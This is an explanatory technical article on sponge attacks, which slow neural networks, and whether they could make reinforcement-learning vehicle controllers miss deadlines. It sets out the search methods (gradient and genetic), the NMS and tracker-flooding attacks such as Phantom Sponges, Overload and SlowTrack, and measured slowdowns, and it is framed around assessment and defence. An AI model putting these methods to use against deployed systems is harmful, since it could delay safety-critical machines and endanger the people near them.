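# Sponge attacks that slow neural networks, and whether they can delay real-time reinforcement learning controllers

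## The attack, the controller and the question

A sponge attack makes a neural network take longer, or use more energy, to process an input, often without changing the network's answer. The input an attacker crafts to do this is called a sponge example. Researchers also use the terms energy-latency attack, latency attack and slowdown attack, where latency is the time between receiving an input and delivering the output. A slow answer is inconvenient and adds expense in a photo-sorting service, but a late answer may be useless to a machine that has to steer or brake by a fixed moment. The attack therefore matters to people who build controllers for such machines with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns how to act from rewards and penalties.

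Security researchers sort attacks on machine learning by the property the attacker violates. According to the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses three: availability, integrity and privacy. An integrity attack changes the model's output, for instance by altering a 30 mph sign so that a network reads it as a 60. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. Sponge attacks are availability attacks, which keep a system from doing its job when someone needs it. *How to jam neural networks*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at the University of Cambridge, introduced sponge examples as adversarial inputs that target availability, and reported slowing language-processing systems by a factor of more than 100.

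An ordinary denial-of-service attack also targets availability, but it does so by flooding a server with requests until its connections or bandwidth run out. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual protections miss a sponge example. It is a single well-formed input of ordinary size, so it passes filters on request rate and payload size, and the extra computation happens inside the model. The most similar older attack is the algorithmic-complexity attack, in which someone picks entries that all collide in a program's hash table and so forces a slow search. A monitor that checks only the quality of the model's answers may also miss a sponge example, because the answers can stay the same.

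Sponge attacks depend on the amount of computation varying with the input. Gu and colleagues list several cases where it does. Many object detectors compare candidate boxes with one another, so the work grows with the number of boxes. Some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros takes more computation. Some networks stop early once an intermediate answer reaches a high enough confidence, and language models keep producing words until they produce a stop signal. The computation in a plain network of fixed size varies little on a common graphics processor, since the standard software generally does not skip scattered zeros. This matters for controllers because many of them contain such a network.

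### The learning loop and the clock

A small vehicle that drives along corridors with a camera can serve as an example. In reinforcement learning, its control program is called an agent. The agent receives an observation (the camera image, perhaps with the wheel speeds) and uses a function called the policy, here a neural network, to map it to an action, such as a steering angle and a speed. The vehicle moves, its surroundings change, and the next observation arrives. During training the agent also receives a reward after each action, positive for progress along the corridor and negative for hitting a wall. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After training, the developer usually freezes the policy and installs it, and the agent continues to map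 observations to actions but no longer receives rewards.

In the textbook version of this loop, the agent observes a state, and the environment stays in that state until the agent chooses an action, however long that takes. A simulator built this way would completely hide a sponge attack, because a policy that took ten times as long to choose the same actions would earn the same reward.

A real vehicle keeps moving while its computer works. Suppose its controller must deliver an action 20 times a second. The fixed interval between actions, called the control period, is then 50 milliseconds (ms). The deadline is the latest moment at which an action is still useful. In the simplest design, it falls at the end of the period, 50 ms after the observation arrives. Suppose image preparation and obstacle detection together take 18 ms, the policy network takes 10 ms, and sending the command to the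 motors takes 2 ms. The action is then ready after 30 ms, which leaves 20 ms of slack. Gu and colleagues write slack as S = d − f, where d is the deadline and f is the time at which the computation finishes. If S is negative, the action is late by an amount called the tardiness.

The slowdown factor is the running time under attack divided by the running time on the matching clean input. How large a factor an attacker needs depends on which part of the computation the attack reaches:

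- To use up the 20 ms of slack through the policy network alone, the attacker must stretch its 10 ms to more than 30, a factor above 3.
- Through the detection stage, a factor of a little over 2.1 is enough.
- If the policy were a very small network that ran in 1 ms, with everything else unchanged, the attacker would need to slow it more than 30 times.

So a slowdown factor on its own does not tell an engineer whether the vehicle will be late.

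The right deadline also depends on the situation, and is not always the end of the period. A vehicle may safely hold its last command for another period or two if it is moving slowly in an empty corridor, but this may be unsafe if it is moving fast near people. Similarly, Gu and colleagues note that the standard levels of driving automation set no universal deadline for perception in cars, and that the acceptable latency depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and controller design.

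### The proposal of 2022

The idea of using sponge attacks against such controllers comes from *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis et al., 2022). The survey compares the known attacks on reinforcement learning with older attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It found that the attacks on reinforcement learning were adapted from those on classifiers, usually some years later. Researchers had shown how to get a spam email past a filter in 2004 and 2005, and the first crafted inputs against reinforcement learning agents followed in 2017. Attacks that poison training data appeared against classifiers in 2012 and agents in 2017, and attacks that copy a model appeared against classifiers in 2016 and agents in 2021.

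Sponge attacks were a gap in this timeline. In the survey's section on future research (5.5), Demontis and colleagues wrote that every availability attack proposed so far against reinforcement learning manipulated the training samples to alter the policy. A sponge attack needs no access to training, and they suggested that it "can potentially be adapted to work against RL". They based this suggestion on the timeline and reported no experiment to test it.

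That argument is weaker for slowness than for wrong answers. An attacker can make a policy choose a bad action only if the action depends on the observation, which is true of any useful policy. Slowing a policy requires the amount of computation to depend on the observation, and many policies do nearly the same amount every time. The transfer of earlier attacks from classifiers to agents is therefore little evidence about whether sponge attacks will transfer too.

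The statement about training samples was also a little too broad by the survey's own classification. Earlier in the survey, Demontis and colleagues classified as an availability attack a case in which a hostile opponent in a two-player game behaves in a way that makes the victim unable to win, without tampering with the victim's training. The gap was still real, because that opponent spoils the victim's decisions without affecting its timing.

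They added two remarks, one of which was that slow inputs might delay a real-time system's response to later inputs. Suppose, for example, that the corridor vehicle has one processor, which handles observations one at a time in order of arrival, and that a single sponge example raises the total computation time from 30 ms to 80 ms.

| Observation arrives | Computation starts | Action ready | Deadline | Slack |
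| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms (sponge example) | 0 ms | 80 ms | 50 ms | −30 ms |
| 50 ms | 80 ms | 110 ms | 100 ms | −10 ms |
| 100 ms | 110 ms | 140 ms | 150 ms | 10 ms |
| 150 ms | 150 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms | 20 ms |

The second observation is ordinary, but its action is still late. The controller has recovered by the fourth. If every observation took 80 ms, it would never recover, because each one would add 30 ms to the backlog, and the tenth action would come 350 ms after its observation. A designer can avoid the queue by having the controller discard old observations and take the newest, but then the vehicle gets no new action in some periods. Whether the remark holds for a given controller therefore depends on how its software handles observations that arrive while it is busy.

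Demontis and colleagues also remarked that attackers can slow a model by altering the code that trains it. They cited work by Cinà and others on what is now known as sponge poisoning, which tampers with training so that the finished model needs more computation to run. An attacker who does this need not put anything in front of the vehicle's camera. The cited work was not on reinforcement learning.

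The current version of Demontis, Gupta and colleagues' survey, *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, cites work from as late as 2026 and no longer says that sponge attacks can potentially be adapted. It also drops the remark about later inputs. It still lists altering the training code among the things an attacker might do, but no longer in connection with slowness. The survey now calls availability attacks "such as sponge attacks that delay system responses" especially critical in real-time driving, and states that attacks aimed at slowing machine learning systems "have never been demonstrated against RL systems". This wording is more urgent about the danger and more explicit about the missing evidence. "Especially critical" describes what would follow if such an attack worked, and the survey does not measure how likely that is.

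Demontis and colleagues also say that an agent driving on a highway among human drivers must be guaranteed to operate in real time, but that small delays may be more acceptable in an area without pedestrians or drivers.

### Slow answers, slow training and bad learning

In this literature, "availability" covers several kinds of harm to a learning system, so readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

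A sponge attack does harm by making a trained model answer slowly. A vehicle may be driving under an excellent policy and still receive the action for a particular observation too late.

If someone slows the simulator or the training computers, the developer might wait three weeks for training to finish instead of one. The trained policy can still run as fast as before, so the vehicle meets its deadlines.

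The availability attacks on training that the survey describes teach an agent to choose the wrong actions. In one, by Majadas and others, the attacker doesn't know the policy but picks a state and sometimes, when the agent reaches it, turns a reward into a penalty or the reverse. In others, the attacker changes the rewards so that a robot learns to travel to a place the attacker chose. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car whose poisoned rewards teach it to drive consistently on the wrong side of the road. None of these attacks lengthens the agent's computation, so their success is not evidence that an attacker can make a controller late.

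Sponge poisoning is the easiest attack to misclassify, because the attacker acts during training but the harm, slow responses, comes afterwards. Gu and colleagues separate the effect from how it is delivered, and treat poisoning as a lasting way to slow the model's responses to later inputs. It need not lengthen training or impair what the agent learns.

Different measurements distinguish these harms quite well. Timing the finished policy on a fixed set of observations, on the vehicle's own computer, shows whether its answers are slow. The training logs show whether the run was slow. The simulator that waits for each action is good for detecting bad learning because slowness cannot affect the score there, but for the same reason it is useless for detecting sponge attacks.

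Assessing a particular controller starts with measuring whether any input slows the policy network on the hardware that will run it, and by how much. The rest of the pipeline comes next, because in a vehicle like the one above, detection takes more of the control period than the policy does, so a smaller slowdown factor can cause a missed deadline. To judge whether a delay is dangerous, the assessor converts it into a control error, such as centimetres off course or metres of extra stopping distance, and then uses experiments on learned controllers to check how far to trust that calculation. The assessor also inspects the training code and delivered weights for tampering that took place before the vehicle was deployed, and finally sets limits on the computation so that a slow input cannot delay the vehicle for longer than it can safely tolerate.

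## Testing the network itself: the original sponge examples

The first question about a controller is whether any input makes its policy network run longer than usual. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces the standard methods for finding such inputs and covers language and image networks, but no controllers. A revised version (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds measurements for language models but omits the timings of image networks on a graphics processor (GPU), so someone assessing a controller needs both versions.

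Anyone can slow some networks down by sending a longer text or a larger image. Shumailov and colleagues therefore held input size fixed and asked whether processing time and energy could still differ greatly between inputs. They proposed two possible causes, the number of zeros inside the network and the length of the sequences it processes.

### Zeros that the hardware can skip

Many networks pass their internal values through a function called ReLU, max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero. The next layer multiplies each value by a set of weights. Zeros add nothing to the result, so a chip that detects them can skip those multiplications and avoid some memory traffic. The chip can skip fewer multiplications when an input raises the activation density, which is the share of internal values that are not zero.

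This limits how much the attack can slow the network. Suppose a layer performs N multiplications when none of its values are zero, each multiplication takes time t, and an ideal chip spends no time on zeros. A clean input with density p takes pNt and a sponge example with density q takes qNt, so the slowdown factor is q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/p, which is 2 for a clean density of 0.5 and 4 for a density of 0.25. Real chips also spend time on work that doesn't depend on zeros, such as loading weights, which brings the factor closer to 1.

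The corridor vehicle's policy network from the previous section takes 10 ms, and the attacker needs to stretch this beyond 30 ms to make an action late. If the network has a clean density of 0.5 and runs on an ideal zero-skipping chip, the worst possible input takes 20 ms, so the action is ready after 40 ms, 10 ms before the deadline. An attack on the policy network alone could succeed only if the network's clean density were below a third. Some policy networks use tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh almost never produces an exact zero, so p is close to 1 and the attacker has almost nothing to gain.

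Standard GPU routines are dense, meaning they don't skip zeros, so an ordinary GPU may not slow down at all. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that, for image networks, only hardware that exploits scattered zeros is vulnerable.

### Sequences that grow

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens depends on how familiar the text is. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", whose 16 characters become 4 tokens. One typing error raises the count to 7, and a 16-character string that alternates letters with slashes becomes 16 tokens.

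The output can grow too. A translation model runs once for each output token until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. Each run also refers back to every token in the input and in the output so far. With m input tokens and n output tokens, that makes roughly nm + n²/2 references, so doubling both lengths quadruples this part of the work.

The 1/p ceiling does not apply here, because the extra work consists of additional runs and longer internal sequences. The maximum length that the developer allows limits this extra work. A policy network that maps a fixed-size image to a steering angle and a speed has no sequence to lengthen, which is the main reason the large factors from language models don't apply to it.

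### How the searches work

Shumailov and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights. An interactive black-box attacker doesn't, but can send any number of inputs and measure the time or energy each one takes. A blind attacker can't measure anything, so it has to use an input found on another network and hope it also works on the target.

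The gradient search is for white-box attackers. It starts from an image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect an objective. It then changes the pixels in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. The objective to minimise is

−Σₗ ‖aₗ‖₂,

where aₗ is the list of activations in layer l and ‖aₗ‖₂, their norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The optimiser, L-BFGS, also uses its recent steps to estimate the curvature of the objective, which helps it choose the next step. Shumailov and colleagues didn't use this search on text, because text changes in whole characters and has no small steps to follow.

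This objective rewards large activations, which isn't quite the same as rewarding non-zero ones. Activations of 3, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 3, while four activations of 1 have a norm of only 2. At about the same time, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) developed a similar attack in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, with an objective closer to a count of non-zero activations. They replaced each activation a with tanh(βa), which is 0 when a is 0 and, for large β, close to 1 when a is clearly positive. With β = 10, the first example totals about 1 and the second about 4. They divided the total by the number of neurons, and could give more weight to layers that take longer to run.

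Krithivasan and colleagues also wanted the network to give the same answer as before. They added a penalty, multiplied by a constant c, that grows as the network becomes less confident in its original label. If the label changes, the search raises c; otherwise it lowers c to put more weight on removing zeros. In one version of the attack, they also limited the total change to the image so that a person wouldn't notice it. The original sponge objective includes neither condition.

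The genetic search needs no gradients, so it works on text and on networks whose internals the attacker can't see. It goes as follows:

1. Create a pool of random inputs, for example 1,000 sentences or images.
2. Give each input a score. A white-box attacker estimates the number of operations, and a black-box attacker uses the measured time or energy.
3. Keep the most expensive 10% as parents.
4. Combine pairs of parents. For text, join the left part of one to the right part of the other, and sometimes swap the two parts. For images, take some pixels from each parent according to a random mask.
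5. Change some words or pixels at random, and return to step 2.

For images, Shumailov and colleagues randomly changed only 1% of the pixels, because they found that changing all of them erased the features that had made the parent images demanding to process. They also kept images from at least 20 categories in the pool to preserve variety. Most of the text searches levelled off within 100 rounds.

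### Results on language models

The revised paper reports tests on RoBERTa, a model that analyses text, and on several translation models. Shumailov and colleagues ran them on an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti GPU, an Intel Xeon processor and a simulator of a specialised chip. These are some of the GPU results for the white-box genetic search, relative to natural text of the same length:

| Task | Input length | Time, random text | Time, sponge | Energy, sponge |
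| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.23× | 1.27× | 2.06× |
| Comparing two sentences (MNLI) | 50 | 1.28× | 1.30× | 2.16× |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 10.16× | 20.56× | 26.64× |
| English to French, 2014 task | 15 | 2.51× | 3.89× | 4.32× |
| English to German, 2016 task | 15 | 1.46× | 24.18× | 27.84× |
| English to German, 2018 task | 15 | 1.20× | 26.49× | 30.81× |
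| English to Russian, 2019 task | 15 | 2.46× | 22.85× | 26.43× |

The slowdown varied very widely, even among language models. On the grammar task, sponge examples took barely longer to process than random text, and at shorter input lengths they took somewhat less time than natural text. On the German and Russian translation tasks, random text caused only a modest slowdown, while the search found inputs that caused a much larger one.

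Shumailov and colleagues label the GPU times in these results as milliseconds, but they must be seconds. The sponge examples for the 2016 German task used about 239 joules in a listed time of 2.09 milliseconds, which would mean the GPU drew 114 kilowatts, far above its 250-watt limit. If the time was 2.09 seconds, the GPU drew 114 watts, which is plausible.

The first version had higher headline numbers, up to 70 times the latency and up to 200 times the energy. The factor of 70 came from GPU timings on inputs of length 100. The factor near 200 is a ratio of energy estimates from the chip simulator, although Shumailov and colleagues put it in a column labelled GPU energy.

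A blind attacker, who has to reuse sponge examples found on a different model, is much less effective. Sponge examples found on one translation model slowed that model by a factor of 43 on the GPU, but slowed three other translation models by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3.

The best-known result is a test on Microsoft Azure's commercial translation service. Shumailov and colleagues knew nothing about its internals, so they used response time as the score in the genetic search. They ran the search for 50 rounds with a pool of 500 inputs, each 50 characters long. Natural text took 1 ms on average, and the slowest sponge example took about 6 seconds. All four runs of the search found much slower inputs, though the times rose and fell erratically. The researchers suspected that the service was storing answers to inputs it had seen before.

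This is the source of the often-quoted factor of 6,000. The factor is the slowest response time under attack divided by the average response time for natural text, so it overstates the typical effect. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) repeats it as a plain increase in response time. The effect was still very large, and it was easy to notice because 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long.

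### Results on image networks

Most image networks resize every picture to fixed dimensions, so Shumailov and colleagues could only try to reduce the number of zeros. They tested seven networks that sort photographs into categories. On a simulated chip that skipped zeros and compressed memory traffic, sponge examples used roughly 1 to 3% more energy than natural images. On ResNet-18, for example, energy rose from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules. The simulator was too coarse to estimate time.

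In Shumailov and colleagues' paper, a chip with the optimisations still used about 10% less energy than one without them under the strongest attack on ResNet-18. In slides for a conference talk, they wrote that they had "fully negated benefits from acceleration" for some vision tasks, but the paper's results don't support this.

The GPU timings in the first version are more relevant to a controller, and they show no consistent slowdown. Shumailov and colleagues timed eight image networks. Inputs from the gradient search took longer to process than natural images on only one, GoogleNet, where the time rose from 16 to 18 ms. On ResNet-50 they appeared to run about 35% faster, which is hard to explain by the number of zeros. Inputs from the genetic search appeared to run faster than natural images on all eight networks. The most likely explanation is that the GPU was in a different state when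 it processed the different groups.

In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) repeated both searches on seven of these networks, added two methods of their own, and measured the density after the ReLU steps. Here are their densities next to the GPU times from 2020. The factors q/p and 1/p are approximate because they treat each network as a single layer on an ideal chip.

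| Network | Natural density (p) | Highest sponge density (q) | q/p | Ceiling (1/p) | GPU time, natural | GPU time, gradient sponge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.710 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 7 ms | 6 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.600 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 17 ms | 11 ms |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 27 ms | 21 ms |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 1.14 | 1.96 | 33 ms | 33 ms |
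| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 1.18 | 2.52 | 45 ms | 40 ms |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.556 | 1.16 | 2.09 | 49 ms | 48 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.684 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 11 ms | 11 ms |

The known attacks therefore fall well short of even the modest ceiling. Slowing the corridor vehicle's policy network by a factor of 1.2 would add 2 ms to its running time and use up a tenth of its slack.

Krithivasan and colleagues found larger effects on time when they simulated a zero-skipping chip called Cnvlutin cycle by cycle. Their attack slowed four image networks by factors of 1.12 to 1.43 when the changes to the image had to be nearly invisible, and 1.37 to 1.59 when they didn't. They calculated that in 600 ms, roughly the time in which a self-driving car should detect an obstacle, the chip could process only 21 frames instead of nearly 30. The corridor vehicle would still be on time if its network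 were slowed by a factor of 1.59, with its action ready after about 36 ms.

These factors are probably larger than the 1 to 3% for energy because Krithivasan and colleagues used an objective that targets zeros directly and measured running time on a chip whose speed depends strongly on them. They also found that images crafted on one network removed nearly as many zeros in other networks, but lowered those networks' accuracy by almost 60%. A blind attacker therefore has to do extra work to slow a network without changing its answers.

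Later researchers mostly looked for other weaknesses. Only three of the 19 input-based attacks in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey try to reduce the number of zeros in ordinary image networks. Most of the others target parts of a system whose workload varies by design, such as early exits and the removal of duplicate boxes in object detectors.

### Why flat images leave fewer zeros

Müller and Quiring noticed that the sponge examples and the natural photographs with the highest density consisted mostly of areas of uniform colour. They traced this to three consecutive steps in many image networks.

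The first step is convolution, which slides small pattern detectors over the image. A flat area contains no pattern, so the outputs cluster tightly around zero. The next is batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each output x to

γ(x − μ)/√(v + ε) + β,

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant. Finally, ReLU sets negative results to zero. If γ is positive, a value survives when x is greater than the threshold

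θ = μ − β√(v + ε)/γ.

Müller and Quiring found that θ is more often negative than positive in common networks. Suppose θ is −0.2. If a flat image gives outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, all of them exceed θ and survive. If a textured image gives outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, only 55% do.

This means the attack takes very little computation. The original searches took 23 to 136 minutes per image, depending on the method and network. Müller and Quiring got similar densities almost instantly by drawing pixels from a narrow range of brightness, or by picking the densest photographs from an existing collection. Images that produced high density on one network also tended to do so on the others.

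They measured only density, so their results don't show that any network ran more slowly. The results do suggest testing a controller on zero-skipping hardware by timing it on flat scenes, such as a blank wall that fills the camera's view. The explanation relies on batch normalisation, so a policy network without that step might behave differently.

### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking neural network send each other brief pulses instead of passing numbers through every connection. Chips for these networks do most of their work only when a pulse arrives, so they resemble the ideal zero-skipping chip. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures.

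When they crafted a separate attack for each input, the number of synaptic operations (one for each connection that a pulse travels along) rose by factors of 1.5 to 2.6. The network kept its original answer at least 98% of the time. Each attack took between about 1 second and 4 minutes to find on a powerful GPU, so this method is too slow for a live camera. They also made one fixed pattern per network to apply to every input. These patterns raised the number of operations by factors of 1.09 to 1.24, but changed 9 to 27% of the answers.

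Increasing the number of operations did not generally delay the decision. Raptis and Stratigopoulos defined time-to-decision as the earliest time step at which the network's leading answer matches its final answer. When each input had its own attack, time-to-decision fell by 32 of 300 steps for handwritten digits and 26 of 250 for spoken digits, but rose by 6 of 1,450 for gestures. The earlier decisions may be a side effect of the objective, which rewards extra pulses for the original answer. The fixed pattern delayed the decision on handwritten digits by about 42 steps and had smaller effects on the other two tasks.

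Time-to-decision counts steps in the recording, so it can't show whether a controller would meet a deadline. A chip that took twice as long to process each step would have the same score. The measure also depends on knowing the final answer. The leading answer could match it early, change, and then change back, and a controller couldn't tell when to act. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure for energy use per operation on Intel's Loihi chip. Their evidence is about battery drain, and they preferred attacks that didn't delay the answer, because a delay might reveal the attack.

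### How to measure a slowdown

For a controller, the main measurement should be wall-clock time from when the observation arrives to when the action is delivered, taken on the computer that will control the machine. Timing the policy network separately helps locate a delay. Results from other hardware are a poor guide. In some black-box experiments, Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy varied by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations.

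The test needs at least three groups of inputs of the same size: natural observations from the machine's own sensors, random noise, and sponge examples. It should include many natural observations because running time can vary among them. On the simulated Cnvlutin chip, one network's running time varied by nearly 10% across 500 ordinary images.

Processors change speed as they heat up and cool down, so Shumailov and colleagues first ran about 30,000 inputs until the temperature settled. They also shuffled the three groups together so that any remaining drift affected them equally. They then compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. For the network MobileNet on an ordinary processor, 100 to 300 measurements per group were enough to detect a difference in energy. The difference was only 1.5%, so a statistically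 significant result may not matter in practice. On a GPU, the readings had a standard deviation of more than 15%, and the researchers could not make the comparison.

Averages can hide missed deadlines. If 990 of 1,000 actions take 30 ms and the other ten take 80 ms, the mean is 30.5 ms, but ten actions miss a 50 ms deadline. The tester should report the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum and the share of late actions. Rare misses take many runs to rule out. If none of n independent runs is late, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The corridor vehicle takes 72,000 actions an hour, so showing that it is late less than once an hour would take about 216,000 runs without a miss. The result would still cover only inputs like the ones in the test.

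Several mistakes can make a network look slower under attack than it is:

- Treating density or a count of operations as time. On a dense GPU routine, the density can rise by 20% with no change in running time.
- Treating energy as time. On the grammar task with inputs of length 30, sponge examples used 1.28 times as much GPU energy as natural text but took only 0.82 times as long.
- Comparing sponge images only with random noise. Noise usually gives image networks more zeros than photographs do, which exaggerates the effect. On the simulated chip, the strongest sponge examples for MobileNet cost 8.3% more energy than noise but only 2.9% more than natural images.
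- Running the sponge examples first on a cold machine, when the software is still loading, or last on a hot one that has reduced its speed.
- Stopping the clock at the wrong moment. A program usually hands work to the GPU and carries on before the GPU has finished, so unfinished work from one input can end up in the time recorded for the next.
- Comparing the slowest attacked run with the average clean run, as in the factor of 6,000 for the translation service.
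- Reporting the same measurements that the search used to choose its winners. Suppose 1,000 inputs all really take 10 ms, and the timings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 ms. The slowest will appear to take nearly 15 ms by luck alone. The tester should time the selected inputs again in fresh runs, and use only the new times.

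## Testing components that do variable amounts of work

Unlike an ordinary image network, some parts of a controller may do far more work on one image than on another. In the corridor vehicle, image preparation and obstacle detection take 18 ms, and the action would be late if they took just over 2.1 times as long.

### Finding the variable stages

A tester can start by listing every stage between the sensor and the motors, and what each stage's running time depends on. The design fixes some of these quantities, such as the size of the camera image, but others depend on the scene, such as the number of objects. An attacker who can alter the scene or the image may be able to increase the quantities that depend on the scene. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification, because the input stays the same size but one stage receives many more items than usual.

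| Stage | What its running time depends on | How the time grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector network | Image size | Stays constant for a fixed size |
| Non-maximum suppression | Number of candidate boxes | Roughly with the square |
| Object tracking | Existing tracks and new detections | At least with their product |
| Sorting lidar points into a grid | Number of points | In proportion |
| Network with early exits | Layers it runs before stopping | In proportion, up to the full network |
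| Tree search | Number of simulated futures and cost of each | With their product |
| Iterative optimiser | Number of iterations and cost of each | With their product |

For each variable stage, the tester needs to know how the running time grows with the number of items. The tester can measure this by feeding different numbers of made-up items straight into the stage and timing it. The tester also needs to know how many items an attacker can produce, which depends on the network upstream and on any limits in the software. A limit of 300 objects does not reduce the work inside a stage if the software applies it after that work is finished.

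### Candidate boxes

An object detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, proposes 25,200 for an image of 640 by 640 pixels and gives each one a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates:

1. Discard boxes with a confidence below a threshold, often 0.25.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by confidence.
3. Keep the top box and compute its overlap with each of the others, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
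4. Discard boxes whose overlap exceeds a second threshold, often 0.45, and return to step 3 with the rest.

If no boxes overlap, n boxes require (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This comes to 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so ten times as many boxes need about a hundred times as many comparisons. All 25,200 boxes would need about 318 million.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, published the first attack that used this weakness to slow a detector. They had tried the original sponge attack on a YOLO network, but it failed because most of the network's activations were already non-zero. They then made a single pattern to add to every image, and optimized it to raise the confidence of low-scoring boxes to the threshold, shrink the boxes so that they overlapped less, and preserve the detection of real objects. They described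 the worst-case running time as factorial, but each round in their description removes at least one box, so the sum above is the correct worst case.

On YOLOv5, Shapira and colleagues' strongest pattern raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 80 to 19,200 and the NMS time from 2.2 to 37.1 ms. With this pattern, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had originally found. A gentler pattern preserved 77% of the objects, raised the NMS time to 13 ms, and increased total detection time by 45%. If the strong pattern slowed the corridor vehicle's 18 ms stage by the factor of 2.5 that they measured on video, the vehicle would be late. It would still be on time with the gentler pattern. An attacker may therefore have to choose between causing a missed deadline and going unnoticed.

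Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) simplified the attack in *Overload*. They timed NMS on made-up boxes and found that fixed overheads dominate when there are few boxes, after which time grows with the square of the number of boxes. Whether the boxes overlapped changed the time by only about a factor of two, since common GPU software computes the overlap of every pair anyway. They therefore dropped the terms for box size and overlap and raised the confidence of as many boxes as possible, concentrating on parts of the image that had few.

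Hardware made a large difference to the result. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes NMS as a loop in which the GPU computes overlaps and the CPU discards boxes, so the speed of both can matter. These are average times per image with YOLOv5:

| Attack | Hardware | Clean | Attacked | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 (laptop) | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms | 2.5 |
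| Overload | Jetson NX (small embedded computer) | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10 |
| Overload | GeForce 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| Overload | A10 (data centre) | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| Overload | A100 (data centre) | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |

The factor of ten often quoted for Overload comes from the Jetson. The Jetson row is the most relevant to a small robot, which is more likely to carry an embedded computer than a data-centre GPU.

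Both attacks are white-box, and the researchers carried them out digitally by changing the pixels directly. Shapira and colleagues' pattern for YOLOv5 had no effect on the running time of YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but a pattern trained on all three models slowed all three.

Monteuuis and colleagues later re-tested four NMS attacks, including these two, in an evaluation called EVADE. Gu and colleagues' survey reports that the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes, and that the fixed patterns failed even when moved from one driving dataset to another. The newer YOLOv8 also sends at most about 8,000 boxes to NMS, which cuts the maximum number of pairs roughly tenfold. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that these attacks cannot make NMS on a GPU exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms.

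That conclusion rests on timings of made-up boxes rather than of each attack on each platform. It is also less reassuring for fast controllers, because the budget is two to ten times the corridor vehicle's 50 ms control period. On the 1080 Ti, Overload added 51 ms, which is within the budget but longer than that period.

### Tracks that accumulate

A vehicle also has to match each pedestrian's box in the current frame to the same pedestrian's box in the last one. Many trackers predict where each known object, or track, has moved, then compare every track with every new detection and match the best pairs. They keep an unmatched track for some time, for example 30 frames, in case something has briefly hidden the object.

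This memory lets an attacker build up work over time. Suppose the detector passes on at most D boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a lost track for R frames. The attacker can then create up to about RD tracks, and comparing them with D new boxes takes RD² comparisons. With D = 300 and R = 30, that is 9,000 tracks and 2.7 million comparisons per frame, so capping the boxes alone does not prevent the build-up.

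Trackers usually accept a new object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the image into regions and makes false boxes appear in one region just long enough for the tracker to accept them, then moves on to the next. It returns to each region before the tracker would delete the tracks there.

Ma and colleagues tested four trackers on three desktop GPUs. With YOLOv5 and a simple tracker called SORT on an RTX 2080 Ti, SlowTrack raised the total time from about 21 ms to 1,082 ms. On the same system, Overload raised it to 411 ms and Phantom Sponges to 199 ms. Their reported average of "28.4 times" for SlowTrack is the added time divided by the clean time, so processing took 29.4 times as long on average.

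Ma and colleagues also tested the consequences in a driving simulator with Baidu Apollo, a full set of self-driving software. The car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, about 30% with those of the earlier attacks, and never without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but its detailed results average 95%.) They did only ten runs for each combination of tracker and scenario. They injected modelled delays directly into Apollo without showing it the altered images, so the experiment tests the effect of the delays, not the complete attack.

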